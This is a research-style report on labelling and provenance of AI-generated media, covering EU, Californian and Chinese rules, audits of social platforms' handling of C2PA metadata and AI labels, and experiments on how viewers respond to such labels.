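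### The legal definition of a deepfake

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person ...".

The European Commission reads "existing" in the second condition to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented politician giving a speech can be a deepfake. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not one, because nobody is likely to mistake it for a real event.

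The fourth condition depends on the audience and the setting. A realistic AI-generated background might deceive viewers of a documentary but not necessarily viewers of a feature film. Content can meet the condition even if its creator did not intend to deceive anyone. If children or people who know little about AI are likely to see the content, it can be enough that they would believe it.

If the magazine prints the harbour picture with the AI-generated lighthouse in a news report about the town, the picture probably counts as a deepfake and needs a visible label. The AI service's machine-readable mark does not count as that label, because readers should not need special software to notice the label. If the picture were part of an evidently artistic or satirical work, the magazine could disclose the use of AI less intrusively.

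The staged photograph of a massacre is not a deepfake under this definition, since no AI was involved.

The AI Act's labelling duty also has a large exception for personal use. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it. The AI company must still mark the file. That mark is then the only disclosure the Act requires, and its usefulness depends on the platform.

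### What EU platforms have to do

A platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer under the AI Act. The guidelines say platforms are "strongly encouraged to preserve the marking", but a platform that deletes it does not breach Article 50.

Signatories to the code of practice promise to retain existing marks, including metadata, as far as feasible when their AI systems transform content. Meta has therefore promised to keep the metadata when a user edits a signed lighthouse picture with its image editor, but not when the user posts the same picture on Instagram. The code also requires signatories to prohibit users from deliberately removing marks and bars signatories from selling tools for that purpose.

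The EU regulates platforms mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA). Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", for instance to elections or public health. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to reduce these risks, along with a simple function that lets users declare such content. The article covers more than the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, because it includes pictures faked without AI.

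Rijsbosch and colleagues describe labelling as an expectation and not a direct obligation, since a platform may choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections strengthen this expectation by recommending that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the label when users reshare the content. This recommendation concerns the on-screen notice, so a platform could follow it even after discarding the C2PA manifest.

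The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage. To fine a platform over missing labels, the Commission would have to show that its measures as a whole were inadequate, which is harder than showing that a file is unmarked.

### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. AB 853 amended the act in October 2025, moving its start to 2 August 2026 and adding duties for platforms and camera makers.

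The original duties apply to companies whose generative AI system has more than one million monthly users and is publicly accessible in California. They cover images, video and audio, but not text. Such a company must put a "latent", or hidden, disclosure into everything the system generates. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the disclosure gives:

- the company's name
- the name and version of the AI system
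- the date and time
- a unique identifier

This is more than the EU requires, but the disclosure can give the details through a link to a permanent website, so a watermark with an identification number could be enough. The disclosure must follow widely accepted industry standards and be extremely difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Metadata alone meets the requirement on standards well but the one on removal badly. The company must also offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label.

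AB 853 introduces the other duties in two stages. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check uploaded content for provenance data that follows an established standards body's specifications. They must tell users when reliable data shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it, and let them inspect the data. Where technically feasible, platforms may not knowingly strip this data or its digital signature. These rules apply to social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines if they have more than two million monthly users.

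Also from that date, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required disclosures. This rule affects some of the open models that Article 50 leaves out.

The duties for cameras follow on 1 January 2028 and apply to devices, including phones and voice recorders, first produced for sale in California on or after that date. By default, the device must embed the name of its maker, its model and the time of recording, although users can switch this off. The Act sets no standard for how well the device must protect its signing key, so a phone as vulnerable as the ones Buchanan used could presumably comply.

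The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest platforms.

### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. AI services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public, and an "implicit" label in the file's metadata. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so metadata alone is enough for the implicit label.

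The standard defines the format of the metadata:

```
"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "…",
  "ProduceID": "…",
  "ReservedCode1": "…",
  "ContentPropagator": "…",
  "PropagateID": "…",
  "ReservedCode2": "…"
}
```

The first three fields record that the content is AI-generated, which service made it and the number that service gave it. `ContentPropagator` and `PropagateID` record the platform that distributes the content and that platform's number for it. The reserved fields can hold data that protects the record against changes, but the standard does not require a signature. Without one, the values are as easy to change as Exif data.

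Chinese platforms must look for this metadata in uploads, and the result determines what they show:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

In all three cases, the platform must also write its own name or code and a content number into the metadata. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The Measures set no fines and leave penalties to existing laws.

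### Which rules protect a record after upload

| Rule | Must the platform keep the uploaded record? | Must it show viewers a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, though the Commission encourages it | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Not necessarily, but it is an expected way to reduce risks from deepfakes |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the record follows a recognised standard and keeping it is feasible | Yes, if the record reliably shows AI or a camera |
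| China | Not expressly, but it must write AI metadata of its own | Yes |

Of the four rules, only California's directly addresses the stripping of metadata, which Rijsbosch and colleagues found to be common, and it has not yet taken effect. China bans malicious deletion, but a platform that discards a C2PA manifest while shrinking a picture would probably not be acting maliciously. The platform could comply with China's rule by reading the Chinese label, displaying a notice and writing a new label into the smaller file.

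California protects only "system" provenance data, which nobody can reasonably link to a particular user. A platform could therefore remove a photographer's identity assertion. Limiting protection to system data addresses some of the privacy objections to such laws.

If a platform shrinks a picture but keeps its manifest, the manifest is no longer valid, because its hash does not match the smaller picture. AB 853 does not specify whether the platform must then sign a new manifest.

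## Tests of what social media platforms keep and label

California's ban on stripping provenance data does not start until January 2027, so the audits published so far mostly describe what platforms do by choice. An auditor uploads a file with a known AI mark and checks whether the platform shows viewers an AI label. Some auditors also download the file to see whether the mark is still there. The two results can differ because a platform can read a manifest during upload, show a label and then discard the manifest, or keep the manifest but show no label.

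### One video on eight platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the simplest test. In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the video's Content Credentials named Sora and OpenAI and disclosed the use of generative AI. They then posted the video to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube with default settings.

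None of the eight platforms kept the credentials or gave viewers another way to see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and it put the notice in the video's description, which viewers have to click to read. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

One video is too few to estimate how often a platform labels AI content. It is better evidence of whether the platform strips manifests, because a platform normally runs all uploads of the same type through the same software. If that software removes the manifest from one video, it probably removes manifests from most other videos too.

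TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, whereas Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. Membership of C2PA made little difference. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sat on the coalition's steering committee, while Snapchat had no apparent connection to C2PA. TikTok was an ordinary member at the time and joined the committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

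### Two audits of five platforms

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published a larger audit in the same month. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

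In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the files posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

These rates depend heavily on which marks each platform's software can read. Meta AI wrote the IPTC source type into a picture's ordinary metadata, while Google and OpenAI put it in a C2PA manifest. IPTC inferred from the results that, of the two, LinkedIn read only the C2PA manifest and Instagram read only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's manifests, which followed a different version of the C2PA specification from OpenAI's.

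LinkedIn therefore recognised the files of two of the three companies, and Pinterest recognised those of a different pair. Both platforms scored 67%, as they would if the auditor used equal numbers of files from each company. Both would have scored 100% on files from OpenAI alone, and LinkedIn would have scored zero on files from Meta alone. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the source type in both places, which would help even if no platform changed its software.

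The device used for the upload also affected the result. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes an earlier test in which saving an AI video on a laptop before posting it elsewhere was enough to remove the metadata. Some losses that look like stripping by a platform may therefore happen before the upload, which an auditor can rule out by checking the file immediately before uploading it.

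### Seventeen files from ten AI tools

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested fewer files but more AI tools. On 21 September 2026 they prompted ten tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Three tools supplied only one of the two, which left nine images and eight videos. The researchers checked each file for marks with four free services, posted it from an empty account with standard settings, and looked for an automatic label 24 hours later. They made 59 uploads in total, with only the videos going to YouTube.

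The platforms labelled 36 of the 59, or 61%. The table gives the number of labelled uploads out of all uploads for each tool.

| AI tool | Machine-readable marks | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID watermark | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 |
| Grok | C2PA | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| HappyHorse | Chinese AI label | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
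| Meta AI | IPTC source type | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | n/a |
| Runway | C2PA, SynthID watermark | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | n/a |
| OpenAI | C2PA; SynthID on the image only | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| Adobe | C2PA | 2/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| Luma | None | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| Kling AI | Chinese AI label | 0/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| **Total** | | **14/17 (82%)** | **10/17 (59%)** | **7/17 (41%)** | **5/8 (63%)** |

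The study's abstract describes the 61% as a rate for content with standard provenance signals. That is slightly inaccurate, because only 15 of the 17 files had such signals. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark. Without them, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

Platforms did not always label files that had readable manifests. TikTok's published policy lists C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods, but TikTok labelled neither OpenAI file, even though the Content Credentials Verify site could read both manifests. X labelled files from Grok, which is made by its sister company, but not those from Adobe or CapCut, although all of them carried C2PA data.

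Some labels must have come from other evidence. YouTube labelled Luma's video, perhaps using an internal detection system it introduced in May 2026. Instagram's published methods do not explain why it labelled Luma's image. HappyHorse and Kling AI both use the metadata format that China prescribes, but Instagram and YouTube labelled HappyHorse's video and not Kling AI's.

The results mark seven of the 36 labels differently, six on Instagram and one on YouTube, apparently because these appeared only in the post's description. If so, 29 of the 59 uploads (49%) had a label that viewers could see without clicking. Instagram's rate would fall from 82% to 47%, below TikTok's, which would stay at 59% because TikTok shows all its labels directly.

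The differences between platforms also rest on very few files. TikTok is ahead of X by only three uploads. In 21 cases, Instagram, TikTok or X received both an image and a video from the same tool, and in 18 of those the platform labelled both or neither. The test is therefore closer to a sample of ten tools than of 17 independent files. The researchers say that posting everything from one new account in a short time may also have affected the results.

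### What was left in the downloaded files

Before deleting the posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded what they could: the videos from Instagram, everything from TikTok, the images from X, and the YouTube videos through the uploader's own account. They then repeated the four checks.

Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification services detect, such as SynthID. Only four of the 17 files had carried a SynthID watermark that the researchers could detect, so most of the others had no hidden mark to find once their metadata was lost.

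TikTok consistently added its own marks. Files downloaded from posts it had labelled contained one signal in the metadata and another that the Verify site could read. YouTube did this for some videos. The next platform can tell from such a mark that AI was involved, but the mark does not restore the AI service's signed record of how it made the file.

The researchers describe the stripping only in general terms, without a count for each platform, so their results can't provide a stripping rate to compare with the 61%. Their finding does match the Post's from a year earlier. The loss matters most when somebody downloads an AI video from one platform and reposts it on another. Even if the first platform labelled the video correctly, the second receives a file without the manifest and has to guess whether the video is AI-generated.

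### Deepfakes already in circulation

Upload tests use files with every mark left in place, but people who want to deceive can remove the marks before uploading or choose a tool that adds none. To see what viewers encounter, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five connected with AI, such as "deepfake".

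Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 from the risk searches and 100 from the AI searches. Using a definition based on EU guidance, they found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them from the risk searches. Of those 43, 14 (33%) carried an AI label, which is the study's headline figure. Where the platforms showed view counts, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

The abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count seems to include labels that creators switched on themselves. Excluding those would have been difficult because the data from X and YouTube did not reliably separate the two kinds. On Instagram and TikTok, where the data did, creators had added about 40% of the labels in the full collection. The 33% is therefore better read as the share of deepfakes with any label in the platform's own format, and the share that platforms detected themselves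 may be lower.

The figure is also imprecise. If the 43 deepfakes were a random sample of all similar posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%.

The researchers also had to decide by eye which posts were deepfakes, which is a more basic difficulty. Two people judged each post in the main part of the sample, and they agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. They settled their differences by discussion, sometimes after searching the web or inspecting the account. They also judged each post as a viewer with little digital experience might, which makes more content count as deceptive than a stricter test would.

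They counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had marked as unclear or apparently genuine carried an AI label from the platform. Including the missed fakes could raise or lower the 33%. For example, 20 more deepfakes in the risk searches that nobody recognised would lower the rate to 14 of 63 (22%) if none of them had a label, or raise it to 34 of 63 (54%) if all of them did. Platforms could have labelled such fakes by reading marks that people cannot see.

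The figure also does not measure how well platforms read provenance metadata, because the researchers could not know whether an unlabelled deepfake had carried a mark when its creator uploaded it. The gap between 61% in the upload test and 33% here might come from creators who removed marks, tools that never added them, or earlier platforms that stripped them.

For the full set of 10,722 posts, the study reports how many had labels but not how many needed one:

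| Platform | Labelled posts, risk searches | Labelled posts, AI searches | Labels visible without a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% |

X's 1% could mean that it labels less AI content than the others or that its search results contained less of it. The rates for the AI searches are higher partly because someone who writes "made with AI" under a video has little reason to hide its origin and may also have switched on the label.

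### How many AI tools mark their output

A platform can read a mark only if the AI tool added one. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 image generators before the EU's marking duty applied. The researchers chose them mainly from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store and from popular models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They generated at least two images with each tool, one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump at McDonald's (or of a flooded river, if the tool refused). They then inspected the files, the documentation and any available code.

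Nineteen of the 50 (38%) used some machine-readable mark:

| Type of generator | With a mark |
|---|---|
| Companies using their own model in their own product | 8 of 10 |
| Apps and websites that pay for access to another company's model | 6 of 15 |
| Models and demonstrations hosted on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Apps and websites that do not disclose whose model they use | 3 of 15 |

Even 38% overstates how many generators consistently marked their images, because five of the 19 marked only some. Twelve generators used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark; Gemini used both. Only five, or one in ten of all the generators tested, wrote C2PA records.

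The same model could produce marked images in one product and unmarked ones in another. Stability AI and OpenAI marked images in their own services, but apps that paid to use their models did not automatically mark theirs. The Washington Post found that, in October 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark. This had apparently changed by September 2026, since the Sora video in the upload test came from OpenAI's developer site and contained a manifest.

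The audit gives an obscure phone app the same weight as ChatGPT, so it does not mean that 62% of AI images lacked a mark. The researchers could detect only watermarks with a public detector, so they would have counted a company as having none if it used a private watermark and did not mention it in its documentation.

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the public detection tools that new laws in California and the EU require. Seven of 13 companies did not appear to have one. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own AI tool. When a detector fails to recognise a suspicious picture, a journalist cannot tell whether the picture had no mark or the detector missed it.

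### Why platforms discard the record

Platforms have offered auditors little explanation. When The Washington Post asked about its test, Google said that adoption of Content Credentials would take time. Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. In background conversations with Indicator, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute its results and said that labelling was a work in progress.

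Rijsbosch and colleagues repeat the usual technical explanation that platforms strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy. The bandwidth argument is stronger for small pictures than for video. A 100-kilobyte manifest would add 50% to the size of a 200-kilobyte photograph, but only 1% to a ten-megabyte phone video.

Privacy is a better reason to delete metadata, because deleting all of it is the simplest way to be sure that a photograph's location is gone. A platform could instead delete the location and keep the AI source type, but this takes more work, particularly if the location is inside a signed manifest. TikTok writes new marks into downloaded files, which suggests that platforms can provide a record without keeping everything the user uploaded.

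Neither reason explains why a platform would read an AI mark and show no label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Mantzarlis concluded that platforms were accepting low detection rates for other companies' AI content and leaving users to disclose it.

Platforms also have to weigh the risk of missing AI content against the risk of wrongly labeling genuine photographs. For this reason, YouTube lets creators remove a label that came from its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals.

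### Comparing the audits

Placed in order, the results look like rapid progress:

| Audit | Test material | Platforms | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files from three companies | 5 | 14% to 67%, depending on the platform |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools | 4 | 61% |

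But the audits tested different platforms and tools. The September test left out LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had done best in March, and added X. It also used seven tools that the March audit did not. The two Indicator audits are easier to compare, and every platform except Instagram improved between them. However, part of that improvement came from the AI companies, because Google had begun to write C2PA metadata more consistently. Such a change can raise a platform's rate even if the platform's software stays the same.

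A fairer comparison of March with September uses only the platforms and companies that appear in both. Instagram labelled 14% of the images in March and all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI in September. Five files is a small sample, but this result would be very unlikely if nothing had changed, so Instagram had probably improved. It may have started to read C2PA manifests, which it apparently ignored in March.

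The evidence for the other two platforms is much weaker. TikTok labelled three of the five files, compared with about a third in March, and YouTube labelled one of two, compared with about half. YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's files in March but did not label the OpenAI video in September, perhaps because that video came from the developer site.

The marking rates for AI tools, 38% in 2025 and 15 of 17 files in 2026, are also not evidence of an increase, because the later test used only well-known tools. Among companies with their own model and product, eight of ten already marked their images in the earlier audit. In September 2026, nine of the ten tools tested did.

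Audits of posts already online differ even more. A June 2025 study by the research group AI Forensics, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found labels on about half of the AI posts it identified on TikTok and under a quarter of those on Instagram. Unlike the September 2026 study, it also counted AI hashtags in captions as labels.

Platforms have changed their rules again since the September test. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 11 November, in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, that X had begun testing automatic detection and labelling of AI posts. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, Meta has required labels since 2 December on AI images that people could mistake for real photographs, and Instagram and Facebook may stop recommending an image until it is labelled. Instagram's earlier rule for creators covered video and audio but not images. The next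 audit of public posts may therefore find more labels even if no platform reads or keeps more provenance metadata than before.

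## Experiments on how readers respond

People can see a notice about a picture's origin and still misjudge the picture. Experiments have tested two kinds of notice. Detailed provenance gives a file's history, such as who signed it, when, and what edits they made. An AI label is a short phrase, such as "AI-generated", without the rest of the history. Findings about one may not apply to the other.

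### Detailed provenance in a mock Twitter feed

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Six came from the fact-checking site Snopes, which had investigated their histories, and three from news outlets. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They rated the items first without provenance information, then again with an icon on each item that opened a panel with two or three manifests, laid out according to C2PA's guidelines.

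Each participant saw two deceptive composites, each made from several pictures. The panel revealed this and showed the originals. Average agreement with the false claim fell by 0.92 points for the composite posted as entertainment and by 0.82 for the one about national affairs. Participants still ended about one point from the right answer.

The panel was less useful when the picture was genuine and the caption false. One item was a real photograph of a meteor over a volcano. The camera angle made the meteor seem to fall into the crater, and the caption said it had. Among unaltered entertainment items, average agreement with the claims rose by 0.21 points but became no more accurate. A clean record apparently made both true and false captions more believable. The staged photograph of a massacre would pose the same problem.

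The experiment had no control group that rated the feed twice without provenance information, so some of the change may come from taking a second look, or from participants guessing that the new icons were meant to change their minds. Comparisons between people who saw different icons on the same item avoid this weakness, and they produced the most worrying result.

### Incomplete and invalid records

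About half of the participants saw a feed in which some records were marked "incomplete" or "invalid". "Incomplete" meant that somebody had edited the file with a program that does not write C2PA records, and "invalid" meant that somebody had tampered with the record. Feng and colleagues deliberately did not explain these labels, as a platform might not when it introduces such icons. The other participants saw the normal icon on every item.

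Agreement fell by 0.43 points for an accurate news picture when its record was incomplete, compared with the same picture under a normal icon. For another accurate news picture, agreement fell by 1.16 points when the record was invalid. The invalid record thus reduced belief in a true picture more than intact records reduced belief in the two composites. The "incomplete" icon had no measurable effect on belief in the deceptive composite that carried it.

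Genuine files can easily end up with defective provenance records, for example when a platform resizes a photograph or a certificate expires. If the viewer's software labels such a record "invalid", the photographer may be worse off than with no record.

Participants' comments suggest that they misunderstood the display, although they rated its clarity 4.11 out of 5 on average. One was unsure whether "invalid" meant that the item had failed a check or that the check had gone wrong. Another wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source", and a third took Adobe's name to mean that somebody had manipulated the image. They were reading statements about the record as statements about the picture. Feng and colleagues tried three icon designs and four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", and found no significant differences between them.

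C2PA paid for this research, and two of the five authors worked at Adobe, but the results were not favorable to the standard. They are also dated, since none of the deceptive items was described as AI-generated and the icons followed guidelines from 2022. In January 2026 Young and colleagues were still urging C2PA or its members to study how people use and interpret provenance displays, including displays that separate high-confidence records from weaker ones.

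### What people take an AI label to mean

Most people understand the literal meaning of an AI label. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 911 people to a control group or to one of ten label designs, which varied in tone, colour and icons, position, and level of detail. According to a summary in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), all ten designs led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content. How much people trusted the label depended on the design.

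Readers draw different conclusions from AI labels. *AI-Generated or AI-Modified* (2025) describes a focus group of 14 people in which some participants assumed that labelled posts were automatically fake, while others saw them as trendy or as advertisements. The group was too small to show how common each reading is, but an experiment on news headlines by Altay and Gilardi (2024) suggests a similar problem. Participants trusted labelled headlines less, even true or human-written ones, because they took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article.

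*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested labels with three levels of detail on 105 participants. Participants rated the more detailed labels as more transparent, but the detail did not change how they engaged with the images. The transparency ratings also measure what participants thought of the labels, not what they learned from them.

### Telling true claims from false ones

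The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues is especially useful because it varied the image and the claim separately. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU each judged 24 posts. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones, and in each set six claims were true and six were false. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image. For a third group, one in three posts was mislabelled, with the label missing from some AI images and added to some human-made ones.

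The researchers considered several possibilities. Labels might remind people to think harder about every post, or only about the labelled ones. Alternatively, people might simply treat a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true. The results fit this last explanation best:

| Image | Claim | Correct answers in the groups with labels, compared with no labels |
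|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | No significant difference |

The benefit was small. For false claims with AI images, people were right 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, or about one extra correct answer in 36. To measure the overall effect, the researchers used a score for how well people separate true claims from false ones:

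*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of true claims that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. Someone who accepts 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones scores about 0.48. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That difference was barely statistically significant and tiny compared with the spread between participants, so it is safer to conclude that labels did not help overall than that they did harm.

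The design also limits how far this score applies to a real feed. Half of the labelled posts made true claims, so the label contained no information about truth and relying on it could not help readers judge the claims. If nine in ten labelled news posts on a platform were false, a reader who disbelieved all of them would usually be right. The experiment is better evidence that people use the label as a shortcut than that the shortcut is always bad.

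Participants relied on labels even when they were wrong. Those in the mislabelling group were worse at spotting false claims with AI images, some of which had no label. Someone who removes the marks from a fake could therefore benefit from a labelling system. Even so, 75.7% of participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. The question may have prompted that answer.

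Labels have even less effect on how people respond to arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, attributed to an AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages moved people's views by almost ten points and that the label made hardly any difference, even though most participants believed it. This is not necessarily a mistake, because an argument for paying student athletes can be equally good whoever wrote it. The source matters more for a picture of a riot, which is evidence of a riot only if a camera took it.

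### Warnings that people believe but do not fully apply

A video may influence viewers even when they accept that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with a one-minute video of a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admitting to taking a bribe. They made a genuine version with an actor, a deepfake with another man's face, and a control version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

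In the second of their three experiments, 275 people saw one of these versions. Some first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". They then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty):

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
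| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession inaudible | −0.29 | n/a | n/a |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points over the control version. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. Of the 47 people who saw the deepfake after either warning and concluded that it was fake, 21 (45%) still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. In the control group, 10% gave the video as their reason for thinking him guilty.

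The other two experiments had similar results. In the first, with 175 participants, 54% of the people who accepted the warning still relied on the confession. The third, with 223 participants, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat. Despite the warning, 56% of viewers believed the confession because of the video, compared with 87.5% of those who received no warning.

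These figures may overstate the problem. The official did not exist, and participants had almost no other information to judge by. Some may have treated the confession as part of a story, much as film audiences consider a character guilty without thinking the film is real. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out. But the figures may also understate the problem, because the specific warning was more explicit than a typical AI label and participants read it just before the video.

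Giving viewers further reasons to doubt a deepfake may not strengthen a warning about it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) used a deepfake of a supposed witness accusing another person of a crime, and found that undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning more effective.

### Less belief in true content

The general warning also lowered the genuine video's rating from 2.18 to 1.49, as the table above shows, without making viewers significantly more likely to call it a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, because they increase doubt without identifying what viewers should doubt.

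Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people also believed true claims less often when the accompanying AI image was labeled. The researchers wrote the true captions themselves because they could not find enough true posts with realistic AI images on fact-checking sites. They expect the effect on news to be small for now, since most news agencies do not yet illustrate articles with such images.

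Lin and Zhang showed science texts to 433 people and found that an AI label significantly reduced the credibility of correct information. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reports that the label could also make false information more credible. Lin and Zhang call this pattern a "truth-falsity crossover effect". The result for false information is unusual, since labels on images have mostly reduced belief in false content.

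*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labelled text on a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than a panel of volunteers. The label lowered perceived accuracy there too. But Li and Yang ran an experiment with articles and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share, so labels often reduce belief but don't always do so.

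### More belief in unlabelled content

Research on fact-checking had already found that when some false headlines carry a warning, readers trust the unmarked ones more. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, tested whether AI labels have the same effect. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with AI images and six with genuine news photographs, and asked whether the events had happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

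On a scale from 0 to 1, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.091 (0.27 standard deviations). Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth as much. Part of that rise is welcome, because many of the unlabelled images were genuine. Belief rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, but the latter increase is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

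Suppose a feed contains three deepfakes and one is labelled, about the proportion Rijsbosch and colleagues found in risky contexts. The label lowers belief in that one by 0.091 and, even at the higher overall rate of 0.019, raises belief in the other two by only 0.038 in total, so it does more good than harm. By this rough calculation, the side effect would cancel the benefit at about five unlabelled false posts for every labelled one. A real feed could reach that ratio, because AI labels do not cover old photographs with false captions.

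The evidence of harm is clearest for human-made images that illustrate false claims. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw labels were more likely to believe these claims. They may have assumed that the platform had checked everything, or the labels may have drawn their attention away from older kinds of deception. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines, so it may be specific to images.

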